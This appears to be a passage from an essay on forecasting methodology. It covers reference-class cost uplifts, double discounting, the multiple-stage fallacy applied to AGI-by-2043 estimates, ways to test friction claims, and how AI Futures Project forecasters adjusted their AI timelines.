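An early application was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Reviewers applied the 57 per cent uplift to the figure without contingencies and got about £400 million. The tram that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned lines and cost £776 million. The comparison is loose because the route changed, but the uplift seems to have been much too small. High Speed 2, a railway from London to the north of England, had a 2013 budget of about £50 billion, roughly a third of it contingency. A government review warned in 2020 that the cost could reach £106 billion, an increase far larger than inflation could explain.

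These two projects are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how well the uplifts did in general. Broader comparisons favour the method. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested it on data from real projects and found that it predicted cost and time better than the usual alternatives, including simulation. Collins's *The outside view* describes a 2012 study of private equity investments in which a reference class did better than a few analogies the investor knew. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use reference classes in addition to traditional methods, which seems about right.

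It is harder to tell whether the British uplifts made budgets more accurate. A proper test would compare similar projects from before and after 2004, and allow for the possibility that a larger budget leads to more spending. If managers know that an extra £57 million is available, some will spend it. The forecast would then look more accurate because the project had become more expensive.

### Discounting twice

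The reviewers in Edinburgh avoided an easy mistake. If they had added 57 per cent to the promoters' £320 million, they would have got £502 million and counted the contingency twice. (In this case they would have been closer, by luck.)

Double counting is common when several people handle a forecast. An engineer adds 20 per cent for bad weather, his manager adds 25 per cent because engineers are hopeful, and the finance department adds 40 per cent because projects overrun. The final figure is 2.1 times the original. Each allowance may be reasonable on its own, but if the finance department based its 40 per cent on overruns against engineers' original estimates, it already covers what the first two were added for.

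Discounting a measured trend for friction has the same problem, as the solar projections showed. Only a new or worsening obstacle justifies cutting the trend further.

Selection can also lead to double counting. Smith and Winkler show that if you correct every estimate with the right prior before you choose, the chosen option no longer falls short of its estimate on average. Someone who has already used such a prior to shrink a 16-fold forecast to 4-fold shouldn't discount it further for being the most exciting forecast he had read that year.

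### Long lists of obstacles

Another way to discount too much is to turn a forecast into a list of requirements and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for a competition about the future of AI. The question was whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

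| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
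| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent, while the judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Even if all the technical conditions were certain, the last five conditions would reduce the product to 38 per cent.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver gave him about an even chance at each, or roughly 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. That result alone proves little, since things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the method's estimates tend to be too low. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages went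 well, they are reluctant to put 97 per cent on anything, and they overlook ways of reaching the goal that skip a stage.

The first of these errors can be very large. Suppose a technology needs ten steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 25 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is 60 per cent, and multiplying ten of those together gives 0.6 per cent. The true chance of completing all ten steps is 30 per cent, nearly all of it from the easy case. Each success is evidence that the technology is easy, so the chance of success rises from 60 per cent at the first step to 80 per cent at the second and 90 per cent at the third.

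Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so any mistake must be in the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that they had taken the conditions seriously. They assumed, for example, that a world on course for this kind of AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Conditioning can also lower the odds, and they assumed that such a world would be more likely to go to war.

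Even so, the result is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each of the ten figures, up to a maximum of 100, raises the answer from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. An average of 79 per cent per step, instead of their 58, would raise it to about 10 per cent. They thought figures that high would feel unreasonable, but 79 per cent isn't unreasonable for a step when every earlier step has succeeded.

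The treatment of wars and depressions is also weak, because these events mostly cause delay, and a five-year delay makes the technology miss a 2043 deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived after 2038. Progress must be fast in most of the cases where the technical steps succeed, so the technology may still arrive in time despite a delay. Nobody can grade the forecast until 2043. The demanding definition, which includes robots and enormous production, makes a low probability more defensible than the title suggests, but the individual guesses are far too uncertain to justify a figure as low as 0.4 per cent.

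A list can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who lists twenty independent ways for a thing to happen, and gives each a 10 per cent chance, will conclude that the thing has an 88 per cent chance of happening. If the right figure for each is 3 per cent, the overall chance is 46 per cent.

### What would count against a friction claim?

In *Friction*, the economist Robert Waldmann argues that people in other fields borrowed the word from Newton to protect theories that don't fit the facts. Newton could say that his laws of motion failed on Earth because of friction, since he could also show that they worked in the sky, where there was almost none, and predicted the positions of the planets to well within measurement error. According to Waldmann, Newton's imitators have no such evidence and mention friction as soon as their theories are compared with any data. He wants them to restate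 their arguments without the word before anyone takes them seriously.

His target is economic theory, but technology forecasters and sceptics can also use friction to make their claims impossible to disprove. If a predicted Martian colony hasn't appeared, the forecaster can say that friction delayed it and that the model was right. The sceptic can predict unspecified difficulties and, if a technology arrives on time, say that it hasn't yet had its full effect.

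A friction claim becomes testable when it names an obstacle and implies something that can be checked separately. At Hanford, physicists blamed xenon-135 for slowing the reactor down. If they were right, the reactor should have recovered over hours, at the rate xenon decays, and it did. It had also run properly before the xenon built up, which gave them a case without the obstacle, much as the planets gave Newton a case almost without friction. Similarly, someone who thinks a lack of customers will hold back hydrogen projects can predict that projects with signed buyers will be finished much more often than the rest.

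Armstrong's argument is about obstacles that nobody can name in advance, so it needs a different test. One could choose a discount beforehand, such as adding 60 per cent to the time until each predicted date, and apply it to fifty forecasts. If the discount is right, about half of the events should arrive before their adjusted dates. If forty do, the discount is too large, and if only ten do, it is too small. The tester would have to choose the forecasts before knowing the results, and the fifty would have to include forecasts of technologies that never arrived.

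The past forecasts used to set a discount should also include cautious ones, because these can help distinguish friction from selection as the cause of overshoot. If bold forecasts overshoot and cautious ones undershoot, the forecasts were too extreme. If cautious forecasts overshoot as well, something in the world is slowing change down. Farmer and Lafond's test on technology costs weakly supports the first explanation. It covered every technology in their sample, not just the exciting ones, and found no clear tendency for progress to be late. But it tested forecasts that extended past trends, so it provides little evidence about forecasts from mechanism models.

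### What AI forecasters do about missing factors

The AI Futures Project explains how it adjusts its model's results, which few other forecasters do. In December 2025 it published a new model of when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which AI was 90 per cent likely to have this ability from 2062 to 2085.

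Daniel Kokotajlo, working with the same model, left his median unchanged and widened the range on both sides. Someone who thinks the model leaves things out, but doesn't know which way they would shift the forecast, should do the same. There is good reason to widen the range, since Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value, they are typically wrong more than a quarter of the time.

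Both men applied the reverse of a friction discount to the next stage, expecting AI to go from automating coding to far surpassing people somewhat faster than the model implied. Lifland raised the chance of this taking less than three years from 43 to 60 per cent, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and on the wider economy. He thought that correcting the model's unknown mistakes would, on balance, lengthen this stage too, but he gave more weight to the factors he could name. By January 2026 his median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AI that outperforms the top experts at almost everything was about a year and a half earlier.

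The history of the model gives Armstrong some support. With Lifland's inputs, the new version put the automation of coding about five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to weaker effects from early automation, which the old model had overstated partly because it neglected diminishing returns and partly because of a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff, a shortage of computing power for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about one year. All these changes made the forecast date later, as one would expect if simple models mostly leave out hindrances.

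AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier again. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027. By their own later judgement, the extra year and a half added in December had moved the forecast the wrong way. That judgement could also be wrong, since the milestone hasn't arrived. In December, Lifland had written that he was glad to have pushed back the previous model's date, so whether pushing dates back seemed right depended on the latest evidence.

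### Plans that need time

Armstrong didn't propose a percentage, and he didn't need one for the decision he had in mind. He still thought the chance of a fast and deadly intelligence explosion was worryingly high, and well worth a great effort to prevent. But precautions that would be useless in that case, such as leaving later generations better tools for controlling AI, become more valuable once a slower course looks possible, even if unlikely.

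One plan might have a 30 per cent chance of working if the explosion is slow and no chance if it is fast, while another has a 5 per cent chance either way. If the probability of a slow explosion is 10 per cent, the first plan works 3 per cent of the time and the second is better. If the probability is 25 per cent, the first plan works 7.5 per cent of the time and is better, even though a fast explosion is still three times as likely. The plans are equally good when the probability of a slow explosion is about 17 per cent.

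To divide effort between faster and slower plans, a planner needs to know how likely each timeline is, and moving a single predicted date doesn't provide that. A planner who replaces a five-year forecast with an eight-year one may start work that takes seven years, and have nothing ready if the original forecast was right. Armstrong concluded only that the slower plans were possibly worth some effort, in case the main approach to making AI safe didn't succeed in time.
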